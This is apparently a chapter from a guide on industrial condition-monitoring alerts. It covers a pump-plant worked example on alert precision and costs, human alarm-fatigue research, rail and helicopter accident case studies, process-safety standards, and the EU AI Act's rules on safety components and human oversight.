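*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) suggests that such assistants could look up past cases, diagnose a fault on request, and raise or check alarms for an analyst to confirm. At the highest level of autonomy, they would write maintenance reports automatically, but only for familiar, repetitive problems such as broken cables and faulty sensors. Analysts would then have more time for worn components, where mistakes are more serious. Penske Truck Leasing takes a similar view of AI in general. It told Transport Topics, in *Smarter Maintenance*, that it uses AI to supplement decisions, not drive them.

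At the pump plant, an assistant could collect the evidence and draft the work order within minutes of the alert. Review and diagnosis take five days, and this might save one or two of them, though the technician would still have to visit the pump. The engineer would approve the diagnosis, and the operations manager would still decide when to stop the pump.

### When there is no time for a review

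In the blood refrigerator described earlier, the blood became warm about two hours after the first sign of trouble, so a two-day review would be too late for a fault like that. If nobody is on duty to respond in time, the plant has to choose between an automatic response and none.

Keeping a person involved is useful when time allows. People know things that no sensor records, such as that stopping the pump today would ruin a delivery. Walker and colleagues point out that technicians on inspection rounds also notice unrelated problems, such as a leaking pipe, that a plant may miss once sensors replace the rounds.

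But a human check doesn't always improve the decision. The Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI would have done alone. People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to act. Walker and colleagues cite research showing that attention drops after about ten minutes of monitoring, and that experts lose skills they no longer use. Frequent false alarms can slow people's responses further.

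Whether to automate a response depends on what it costs when the alert is false. Suppose the pump plant considers stopping a pump automatically after every alert. A controlled stop saves 15,000 if the bearing is failing. If each needless stop costs 4,000, the break-even precision is 4,000 / (4,000 + 15,000), or 21%. The one-flag rule has a precision of only 7%, so automatic stops would lose money:

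8 × 15,000 − 104 × 4,000 = −296,000

An automatic switch to a standby pump might cost only 200 when the alert is false. If it saved the same 15,000, it would break even at a precision of 1.3%, so even the one-flag rule would be precise enough. The plant can therefore automate cheap, reversible responses even when alerts are fairly unreliable, but an automatic stop needs much more reliable alerts.

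Some machines, such as a pump that cools a reactor, are dangerous to stop. For these, the automatic response may have to be a lower load or a switch to standby. Operators also need a way to override the response, and the team should test it beforehand. If the plant relies on the response to protect people, further safety and legal requirements apply.

For slow bearing wear, the pump plant has no reason to automate the stop. Most of its correct alerts leave weeks for review, and a planned repair saves 52,000, more than three times as much as a controlled stop does.

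## Keep people responding after false alarms

Time to review an alert only helps if someone still reviews it. Under the one-flag rule, 13 of every 14 alerts are false. If the team checks every alert and each false alarm costs 1,000, the net gain from using the model is 208,000 a year. If the team gets tired of false alarms and checks only 16% of alerts, more or less at random, it catches about one usable warning a year instead of six, and the gain drops to about 33,000.

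The 16% figure comes from a laboratory experiment in which one alarm in ten was correct, so it may not apply to a maintenance team. After many false alarms, people respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

People who work with alerts have to act when an alert comes, which researchers call compliance, and leave the machine alone when none comes, which they call reliance. The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed this distinction in 2001. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often there is no fault when no alert comes. For the pumps, only 7% of alerts are correct, but more than 99% of the weekly scores that raise no alert come from healthy pumps.

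In theory, false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and missed failures should reduce only reliance. For example, a team that has seen a pump fail without warning has reason to resume monthly rounds with a vibration meter, but no new reason to doubt the next alert.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went outside its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms gave false alarms, and the other missed out-of-range readings.

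| | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, of 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Average time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Correct silences that people accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Missed failures made people less confident that no alarm meant no failure, but didn't slow their response when an alarm sounded. False alarms made that response about four times slower. They also seem to have made people rely less on the alarm's silence, because the group with false alarms followed the target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm sounded. People in the false-alarm group were probably still watching the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people start to see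 the whole system as unreliable. Each group had only about eight people, so these effect sizes are rough estimates.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether false alarms damage reliance. In a larger set of experiments, described below, people trusted the absence of an alarm no matter how many false alarms they had seen. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alerts made pilots less likely to comply but improved their performance on their other task. It is well established that false alarms reduce compliance, but less certain whether they also make people watch the machine more closely.

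### How often people respond

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 people checked containers of product in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. The alarm always caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad. The table shows the results at 10% precision.

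| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Conditions | Usual response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check an alarm | Ignored most alarms and acted on about 16% |
| 2 | 80 | A check took about 8 seconds | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | A check took about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | A check took about 8 seconds, with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms |

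In the first experiment, people acted on almost every alarm when precision was 70% or more. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was partly sensible. The experiment paid the same for every correct decision and deducted the same for every wrong one, so participants who couldn't check the alarms earned the most by ignoring them whenever fewer than half were correct. At the pump plant, a missed failure costs 52 times as much as a false alarm that costs 1,000, so ignoring alarms because most are false would be an expensive mistake.

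Responding to only some alarms is less sensible, but it is common. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of correct alarms, which is called probability matching. Someone who does this and can't tell true alarms from false ones misses a quarter of the real problems even when 75% of alarms are correct.

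If the pump team behaved this way under the two-flag rule, which has a precision of 41%, it would act on about two of the five usable warnings. That is still twice as many as under the one-flag rule, where it would respond to 16% of alerts. If a false alarm costs 500 and the team acts on every alert, the one-flag rule gains slightly more, 260,000 compared with 255,000. At the lower response rates, the gains would be about 42,000 for the one-flag rule and 105,000 for the two-flag rule. The cry-wolf effect is therefore another reason to prefer the two-flag rule.

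### How unreliable can an aid be before it stops helping?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from published experiments that compared people using an imperfect warning aid with people using none. They concluded that an aid does more harm than good when it is right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (*Separation Management*, 2012) did a more formal analysis of 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and estimated this threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

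The 70% figure, which people sometimes quote as a minimum for alerts, is the share of all outputs that are correct, including every time a model correctly raises no alert. The one-flag pump model easily meets it because 98.4% of its outputs are correct, even though 93% of its alerts are false. Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum precision but couldn't establish one.

The FAA's software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was comfortably above the 70% limit when the calculation included a large number of times the software was correctly silent, and below it when the calculation included none. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, but only the one with many false alarms made people clearly worse at detecting failures than they were with no alarm. A maintenance team should therefore look at precision and missed failures separately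 instead of relying on the 70% rule.

### Air traffic controllers who didn't stop responding

Field evidence is more encouraging than the laboratory results. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these included true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

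An unanswered alert is weak evidence that someone has stopped paying attention. The FAA's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of these alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used alert length and controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres were a nuisance.

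Controllers can immediately check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, which may explain why they kept responding. This fits the experiments in which people could check an alarm. A maintenance analyst can look at a trend almost as quickly, but confirming a bearing fault may take a visit to the pump. The controllers' alerts were also far more precise than the pump model's, so their behaviour doesn't show what people do when nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports such a case in aviation, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts in part of West African airspace were false.

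The closest evidence from maintenance is the trucking study. Technicians made more repairs after high-severity alerts, even though about six in seven of those alerts came in a week without a breakdown.

### When a correct alert looks false

An air traffic controller usually finds out within minutes whether an alert was right, but a pump technician may have to wait weeks. An inspection in the meantime can make a correct alert look false, because the model may detect a change in vibration long before anyone can hear or feel the damage.

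Suppose bearing damage becomes audible 14 days before failure, and a technician visits each pump two days after the alert to listen to the bearing. The table shows what would happen with last year's eight correct alerts.

| Alert came this long before failure | Time left at the visit | What the technician hears |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 38, 33, 30, 26 and 21 days | 43, 36, 31, 28, 24 and 19 days | Nothing unusual |
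| 12 and 5 days | 10 and 3 days | A damaged bearing |

The plant would record all six usable warnings as false alarms and confirm only the two alerts that came too late for a planned repair. Its records would show a precision of 2 in 112, or under 2%, when the true figure is 7%. If someone then used these records to raise the threshold or retrain the model, the model could lose the early warnings that make it useful.

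The team can reduce this problem in several ways:

- Check the alert with a method that can detect the fault at least as early as the model. For a bearing, that means measuring the vibration at each frequency instead of listening.
- Record "nothing found yet" separately from "false alarm", and set a date for another measurement.
- Close the alert as false when there is another proven cause, such as a loose sensor, or when the pump has run for 63 days, the typical P-F interval, without a fault appearing.
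- When a pump fails, look back for alerts that someone closed.

Without the 63-day limit, anyone could defend a false alarm by saying that the failure is still coming. The limit also means more open alerts. At any time, about 18 false alarms would be waiting for a final answer under the one-flag rule, and about two under the two-flag rule. The software already scores every pump each week, so most of these alerts need only a quick look at the trend.

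### What driving experiments say about timing and trust

The best-known experiments on alarm timing used driving simulators, where an alarm warns of a collision with the car ahead. Abe and Richardson (2005), in *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, found that drivers expect the alarm before they start to brake, and that their trust fell substantially when it came afterwards. Abe (2005), in *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, reports five studies and concludes that drivers trusted early alarms more than later ones.

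That trust caused problems when an alarm was false or missing. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) found that drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false one and reacted late when an alarm didn't come. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one, and a missing alarm didn't affect them.

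Some of this probably applies to maintenance. A technician who has already heard a bearing grinding learns nothing from an alert about it, and may trust the next alert less. Staff who get used to good early warnings may also cut back inspections and take longer to notice a failure that the system misses.

But the finding that drivers trust earlier alarms more may not apply to maintenance. "Early" in these experiments means seconds, and the driver can see the other car. A technician alerted five weeks before a failure has nothing to see or hear, so an alert that early could reduce trust, at least until the plant has confirmed a few of them. The driving studies don't test this.

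### How many alerts are too many?

The IChemE guide's figure for control rooms is an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, or 144 a day, which is more than the one-flag rule produces in a year. That figure suits an operator who can often deal with an alarm in minutes from the control desk. Reviewing and diagnosing a pump alert takes up to five days and involves several people, so the pump plant's limit of two alerts a week is based on its crew's time. The crew's other work also matters, because in Manzey and colleagues' experiments one extra task was enough to make people ignore alarms they would otherwise have checked.

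Control-room operators also have to cope with many alarms at once. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test whether ordinary control-system records could predict when operators would make errors. They analysed data from 87 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in three scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the hardest, participants had to stop a reactor from overheating while many alarms went off.

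The better of the two models caught 78% of the errors, and 84% of the errors it predicted were real. It was right in 89.5% of all cases, compared with 72% for always predicting success. The number of alarms and the choice of scenario were the strongest predictors, while how quickly people first reacted didn't help predict errors.

This doesn't prove that more alarms cause more errors, because a wrong action can set off further alarms. In the reactor scenario, an error was defined as reaching a high-temperature alarm. The counts also cover each whole scenario, so the study shows that the model can detect an error afterwards, not that it could warn a supervisor in time.

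Comparing the groups gives better evidence about alert load. One group saw every alarm, and another had a system that filtered out the less important ones. The filter reduced errors in the hardest scenario but made no significant difference in the two easier ones. Two other groups had on-screen procedures, and one of them also had an AI assistant. The assistant sped up responses in the easier scenarios but didn't significantly reduce errors in the hardest.

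A maintenance team could keep similar records, such as how long people take to open each alert and how many alerts they close without taking a new measurement. The team would have to find out for itself whether these measures predict missed responses.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Making alerts easy to check has the best support. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect unless people were very busy. But checking took time from other work. When at least half the alarms were false, people who could check completed about 61 units of that work, compared with 75 for people who couldn't. For the pump team, this would mean sending the vibration trend and the readings from similar pumps with the alert, and giving someone time to look at them.

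Cutting the number of alerts helps only if it removes mostly false ones. In the first of these experiments, the group with 10% precision had about 42 alarms per 100 containers and ignored far more of them than the group with 90% precision, which had about 73. If the pump plant limited the one-flag rule to one alert a week, chosen at random, 13 in 14 alerts would still be false.

Graded alerts can separate likely faults from unlikely ones. Of the 112 one-flag alerts at the pump plant, 17 come back the following week. Seven of those 17 are correct, compared with one of the other 95. If all 112 look the same, people learn to expect a false alarm. Marking the 17 as "act" alerts gives people a good reason to take them seriously. Manzey and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that alarms showing the likelihood of a problem improve decisions when people have no other information.

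Stating the same probability on every alert is less likely to help. Manzey and colleagues told participants exactly how often their alarm was right, and many still ignored it. A message such as "7% of these alerts are correct" may even encourage people to stop checking. A message such as "Four in ten alerts like this one were correct, and a missed failure costs 52,000 more than a planned repair" gives them a reason to check. The proportion of correct alerts has to come from the plant's own results, not from the model's raw score.

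Telling people what each inspection found should also help them judge the alerts correctly, but none of these experiments tested it as a way to restore trust. It could reduce trust if most alerts are false, or if the plant records early warnings as mistakes. The pump team should therefore fix its threshold and its inspection records first. After that, a short message such as "we opened the bearing and found pits" would show the technician and the operations manager that the alert was right, even though the pump never failed.

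Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm when missing a real problem would have very serious consequences and nobody can check the alarm. Airline pilots follow such a rule for collision warnings. The pump plant could adopt a milder version and measure vibration within three days of every "act" alert, whatever the team thinks of the previous alert. At 17 alerts a year and 1,000 per visit, the measurements would cost 17,000 a year, about a third of what one usable warning saves.

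## Decide whether an alert can serve as a safety safeguard

So far, a missed failure in the pump fleet has only cost money. Suppose some of the pumps carry a flammable solvent, and a bearing that breaks up at full speed can destroy the shaft seal and start a fire. The plant then has to decide whether the model's alerts count as protection against that fire, or whether the pumps must be safe without them.

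An alert reduces the risk only if it meets four conditions:

- The model detects the dangerous fault itself, and not just other faults on the same machine.
- The alert leaves enough time for a response that removes the danger.
- The alert reaches someone with the authority and the means to act.
- The alert doesn't depend on anything that has already failed.

For the solvent pumps, staff respond to an alert with a controlled stop, which needs five days. Under the one-flag rule, eight of last year's ten failures had an alert at least five days ahead. If staff act on nine in ten of those alerts and the stop always works, the alerts prevent 72% of the dangerous failures. Safety engineers call the remaining 28% the probability of failure on demand. Its inverse, here 3.6, is the risk reduction factor. If bearing failures would otherwise start a fire once in 50 years, the alerts would reduce that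 to once in 180 years.

The result depends heavily on how often staff act on alerts. If they acted on only 16% of them, as in the laboratory experiment on false alarms, the factor would be about 1.15, and the plant could expect a fire every 57 years instead of every 50.

### How process-safety standards treat an alarm

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows a plant to claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 from its ordinary control system. An operator's response to an ordinary control-system alarm normally falls under the same limit. To claim more, the plant has to design, test and maintain the whole chain as a safety instrumented system, from the sensor to the valve or switch that removes the danger.

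The pump alerts reduce risk by a factor of 3.6, which is short of even 10. Many plants estimate risk in factors of ten, so they would give the alerts no credit as a safeguard.

The alarm standard ISA-18.2 requires a plant to record what each alarm means, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it, and how long the operator has. That time has to cover noticing the alarm, working out the cause, acting, and waiting for the process to respond. Companies commonly count a control-room response as protection only if the operator has at least ten minutes, and some require 20 or 30.

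A maintenance alert may give staff days to respond, but more people have to handle it. If an analyst, an engineer and an operations manager each correctly handle 95% of the alerts they receive, only 86% of alerts get through all three without an error. Even with a perfect model, the risk reduction factor could then be no higher than about 7.

A plant would also struggle to prove a factor of 10 from its own records. To show with 95% confidence that the alerts miss fewer than one failure in ten, the pump team would need 29 failures in a row with a timely alert and a correct response. At ten failures a year, that would take almost three years. If the team retrains the model during that time, the earlier failures are no longer evidence of how the current version performs.

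Two protections also reduce risk less if they share a part. Suppose the solvent pumps have both the model and an automatic vibration trip, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail about once in every 100 times they are needed. If half of each one's failures come from a shared vibration sensor, both fail about once in 19. Adding a second model that reads the same sensor would not prevent the failures that sensor causes.

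### East Palestine: three readings of one bearing

On the evening of 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Some were tank cars carrying vinyl chloride, and a fire broke out. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature three times before the derailment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, published the readings as degrees above the air temperature.

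| Detector | Distance from the last one | Reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | Not applicable | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F (57°C) | A low-priority alert to a remote analyst, and no message to the crew |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F (141°C) | A critical alarm told the crew to stop, and the bearing failed while the train was braking |

Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above the air temperature, and to take the car out of the train above 200°F. Crews also had to stop if one bearing was at least 115°F hotter than the other on the same axle. The Salem reading was well below these limits, so the rules didn't require a stop. The crew could have stopped the train but didn't have the analyst's information, and the analyst had no instruction to stop it.

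The alarm at East Palestine was correct and reached the right people, but it came too late because a long freight train can't stop in the distance that was left.

The spacing of the detectors helps explain why. If the reading had risen evenly after Salem, it would have passed 170°F about nine miles further on, more than ten miles before the next detector. A detector halfway would then have read about 178°F and stopped the train. But an overheating bearing tends to heat up faster as it fails, so the reading may have passed the limit later, and a detector halfway might not have stopped the train.

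A rule based on the temperature trend could have used the existing readings. The bearing warmed by 65°F between Sebring and Salem, so a rule that stopped any train whose bearing warmed by more than 60°F between detectors would have stopped this one at Salem. To find out how many healthy trains the rule would also stop, the railroad would have to run it on past readings, as the pump team did with its candidate thresholds.

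The Salem reading was probably also too low. The detectors measure heat from the outside of the bearing, and security cameras in Salem filmed what looked like fire under the train at about the time it passed. A model trained on the detector's readings would have worked with the same underestimate.

### The 2009 helicopter crash: a warning a week before

A helicopter's main gearbox slows the fast rotation of the engines to the speed of the rotor. If it breaks up in flight, the crew may be unable to land safely. Operators therefore look for early damage by collecting metal particles from the oil on magnetic chip detectors and by measuring vibration.

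On 25 March 2009, maintenance staff in Scotland found a metal particle on a chip detector in the gearbox of G-REDL, a Super Puma helicopter. They took action but didn't recognise the particle as a sign that a gear was breaking down, according to the trade publication AIN (2012). IMechE, the British professional body for mechanical engineers, adds that nobody examined a ring of magnets inside the gearbox. These magnets could catch debris before it reached the detector, so a nearly clean detector was weaker evidence of a healthy gearbox than it seemed.

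The helicopter flew for another 36 hours. On 1 April it was returning from an oil platform when the co-pilot made a routine call to say that it was serviceable. Twelve seconds later, the commander sent a Mayday. The gear had fractured, and the main rotor separated from the helicopter. All 16 people on board died.

According to AIN, the pilots' first sign of trouble was a low oil pressure warning 20 seconds before the rotor came off. They couldn't have saved the helicopter in that time, so the warning couldn't count as a safeguard, however reliable it was.

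The particle reached people who could have grounded the helicopter in time, but they misread it. FlightGlobal reports that the helicopter's monitoring system had also recorded chip indications that could have pointed to gear wear, and that people on the ground missed them. The system didn't show chip detections to the pilots either, so the decision to keep flying relied on only part of the evidence.

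### The 2012 ditchings: checks too far apart

Three years later, two helicopters of a related type, the EC225, ditched in the North Sea after the shaft that drives the main gearbox's oil pumps broke in each. Nobody was seriously hurt. *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2014* (Sleight, 2014) gives the official British account of both accidents, including the vibration data from before each failure.

| Date in 2012 | Event |
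|---|---|
| 26 April | A routine review of G-REDW's vibration data finds no rising trend |
| 9 May | After the day's last flight, an amber alert appears for the gear on the shaft. An engineer suspects the sensor, replaces a washer on it and releases the helicopter |
| 10 May, morning | After the next flight, there are amber alerts for the gear and the oil-pump drive. Engineers find no metal on the chip detector in the sump and release the helicopter for "close monitoring" |
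| 10 May, 10:45 | G-REDW takes off, loses oil pressure and ditches after 27 minutes in the air |
| 6 July | The manufacturer limits extra monitoring to shafts in a range of serial numbers, which excludes the one in G-CHCN |
| 21 October, morning | Staff download G-CHCN's vibration data for the last time before the accident |
| 22 October, morning | On two flights, the gear's vibration passes the amber limit and then the red one. The data stay on a memory card in the helicopter |
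| 22 October, 13:22 | G-CHCN takes off from Aberdeen, loses oil pressure after about an hour and ditches |

The gear's vibration first passed the amber limit 4.62 flying hours before G-REDW lost its oil pressure, and 4.75 hours before G-CHCN did. British guidance at the time allowed up to 25 flying hours between checks of the data, or 10 under close monitoring. Even the 10-hour interval was more than twice as long as the warning, so an operator could follow the guidance and still learn of the fault only after the shaft had broken.

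G-REDW's engineers had seen both alerts and followed the maintenance manual. They sent a report to the manufacturer, and the operator's specialist was still trying to reach the manufacturer's support team when the helicopter ditched. The manufacturer later told investigators that it would have advised completing the first ten hours of close monitoring before deciding on an inspection or a new gearbox, so a faster reply would have made no difference.

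In G-CHCN's case, the warning would probably have been usable if someone had read the data card at midday. The helicopter returned to Aberdeen between the morning's flights and the accident flight, and a red alert requires maintenance before the next take-off. The operator checked the data once a day. After the first accident it had checked after every return to base, but it went back to daily checks when the manufacturer narrowed its advice.

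The alert rule also shortened the warning time. It normally required two of the last five readings to pass the limit, and a complete set of readings took 30 to 40 minutes. This delay is small compared with the pumps' nine-week P-F interval, but noticeable when the whole warning lasts under five hours.

### A false warning about the backup

Both helicopters had a backup for lost oil pressure. The crew could spray a mixture of glycol and water into the gearbox, which should keep it running for 30 minutes. Sleight concludes that both helicopters should have been able to reach the nearest airport this way.

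The backup worked both times. But soon after each crew switched it on, a warning light indicated that it had failed, and the checklist required them to land immediately. Both crews were over open sea, so they ditched. The wiring and the pressure switches were incompatible, so the light would always come on after a crew activated the system.

In this case, a false alarm led to a dangerous response. A rule that people must obey every alarm, such as the one airline pilots follow for collision warnings, is only safe if the alarm is reliable or the response does little harm. The incident also shows why a plant should test a safeguard from end to end. The lubrication and the light worked and the crews followed their checklists, but the combination put two helicopters in the water. A test of the complete system under realistic conditions should have exposed the problem.

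The solvent pumps could have a similar weakness. If the model's alert leads to a switchover to a standby pump, the team should test that switchover with the real pumps, valves and alarms, not just confirm that the software sends a message.

### Turøy: no usable warning at all

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off another EC225 as it flew from an oil platform towards Bergen. The helicopter crashed near the Norwegian island of Turøy, killing all 13 people on board. As in 2009, a planet gear in the main gearbox had fractured from fatigue.

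Norwegian investigators found that the crack started at a tiny pit in a bearing surface inside the gear. It then grew beneath the surface and shed few particles before the gear broke. Neither the chip detectors nor the vibration monitoring gave a warning. Operators could not have relied on more frequent checks, a quicker analyst or a lower threshold on the recorded vibration to prevent this accident.

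When a dangerous fault can't be detected in the readings, protection has to come from something else, such as a stronger part or a shorter service life. For example, when European regulators allowed the type to fly again later in 2016, they required a planet gear with lower stresses and a shorter service life, along with more frequent checks for particles.

### What carries over to machine-learning models

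None of these systems used machine learning. The railroad had fixed temperature limits, and the helicopters had chip detectors and vibration limits. Some of the vibration limits were "learned", meaning that software calculated them from the average and spread of each helicopter's recent readings. The accidents therefore provide little evidence of how well a trained model detects faults.

These cases show more about what has to happen after detection than about detection itself. Even with a better model, G-CHCN's memory card would not have been downloaded, and the Salem analyst would have had no authority to stop a train.

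A learned model might have helped most at Salem, by combining the temperature rise between detectors with readings from similar bearings. On the two EC225s, it might also have raised an alert before the vibration limits did. But there are few such failures to train or test a model on, and an earlier alert would have been useful only if the checks were more frequent. At Turøy, investigators didn't find a signal that a model could have used.

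Alert limits that adapt to each machine can miss a slowly developing fault. G-REDW's amber limit for the gear was 0.19 and G-CHCN's was 0.10, so a reading of 0.15 would have counted towards an alert only on G-CHCN. Separate limits make sense if healthy helicopters differ. But software that calculates the limit from about the last 25 flying hours could gradually raise it to match a fault that develops over a longer period. An anomaly model that retrains on recent data can also come to treat such a fault as normal. If the alert is to serve as a safeguard, the team should also keep a fixed upper limit and approve each new baseline before the model uses it.

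The model can still reduce the number of solvent pump emergencies. But its factor is 3.6, based on only ten failures, so the plant should design its fire protection without relying on the model. An automatic vibration trip with its own sensor would be a better candidate for the safeguard, because it needs no review and the plant can test it on schedule.

### When a maintenance model is a safety component under EU law

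The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, which could include some maintenance models if they are safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component".

A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, determines the intended purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

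The plant introduced the pump model to save money on repairs. If the model gives no alert, the plant is no worse protected than before, so the model is probably not a safety component. It could become one if the plant cancels its vibration rounds on the solvent pumps and relies on the model instead, because a model failure could then leave a dangerous fault undiscovered. No court has yet decided when such a model becomes a safety component, so the plant should record which inspections the model supplements and which it replaces.

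A safety component isn't automatically high-risk. There are two main routes:

- **Regulated products.** The component belongs to a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and those laws require an outside body to assess it.
- **Critical infrastructure.** The component protects the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which are among the uses listed in Annex III.

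The Act's preamble cites systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure. The same pump-monitoring model could therefore be subject to different rules at a water company and at a paint factory.

### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or override the output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

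Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. An analyst who can see an alert but can't get anyone to stop the machine would be a poor fit for that requirement.

Neither article sets a minimum warning time. A system could have a clear display, a trained analyst and a stop button and still raise its alerts too late. The lead time needed has to come from the risk assessment, which the Act also requires for high-risk systems. A useful entry for the solvent pumps would give the five days needed for a controlled stop, the share of past failures with at least that much warning, and the name of the person who can order the stop.

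Companies that supply or use any AI system, including an ordinary maintenance model, must already take measures to help their staff understand it. The 2026 amendment clarified that they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. For the pump team, training could cover what a false alarm is, why a normal temperature doesn't rule out a bearing fault, and when a lack of alerts means that a sensor has stopped sending data.

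### The current dates, and the special rule for machinery

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates as of December 2026.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation begins to apply | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
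| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start to apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A buyer should ask when the supplier first sold that version and whether planned updates would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

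The European Union has moved the Machinery Regulation into the part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation itself. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, risk management, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

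According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, manufacturers in principle won't need separate conformity assessments for the AI component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. A pump maker that builds a protective model into its product would deal mainly with the Machinery Regulation.

That regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning on the machine clearly fits this wording. It is less clear whether a model that stays fixed after training does, so a manufacturer should settle the classification with an assessment body before designing the product around it.

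### How aviation decides what monitoring may replace

In civil aviation, the AI Act's high-risk requirements reach airlines and helicopter operators through aviation rules, not directly. The amended law requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

The existing rules on vibration monitoring apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. Britain made such monitoring compulsory in 1999 for passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. EU rules for offshore flights over hostile seas require it on many larger helicopters, and also require the operator to collect the data, analyse the alerts and respond to signs of failure.

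Sleight describes the monitoring on the EC225 as an addition to scheduled maintenance. An operator that wants monitoring to replace an inspection, or to extend the life of a part, has to meet a higher standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 29-2C calls permission to do this "credit". The applicant has to consider how serious a monitoring failure would be and support the claim with evidence, for example from parts that failed in service or from tests with deliberately damaged parts. A controlled introduction into service then checks the system in normal use.

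The pump plant can use the same approach without an aviation regulator. It could run the model alongside its vibration rounds on the solvent pumps, and fit damaged bearings to a test pump filled with water to see when the alerts come. The rounds should continue until the results show that the model finds the dangerous faults at least as reliably as the technicians do.

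## Check the alerts once they are in use

When the pump team replaces a bearing because of an alert, nobody finds out whether the pump would have failed. The better the team responds, the fewer failures follow the alerts, so a good model can seem to produce mostly false alarms.

If the two-flag rule performs as it did in the test year and the team repairs all five pumps with a usable warning, the two pumps with late warnings and the three with no alert will still break down.

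| | If nobody had acted | In the plant's failure log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 5 |
| Alerts followed by a failure | 7 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Precision | 41% | 12% |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |
| Usable recall | 50% | 0% |

A manager who judged the model by the log might switch it off.

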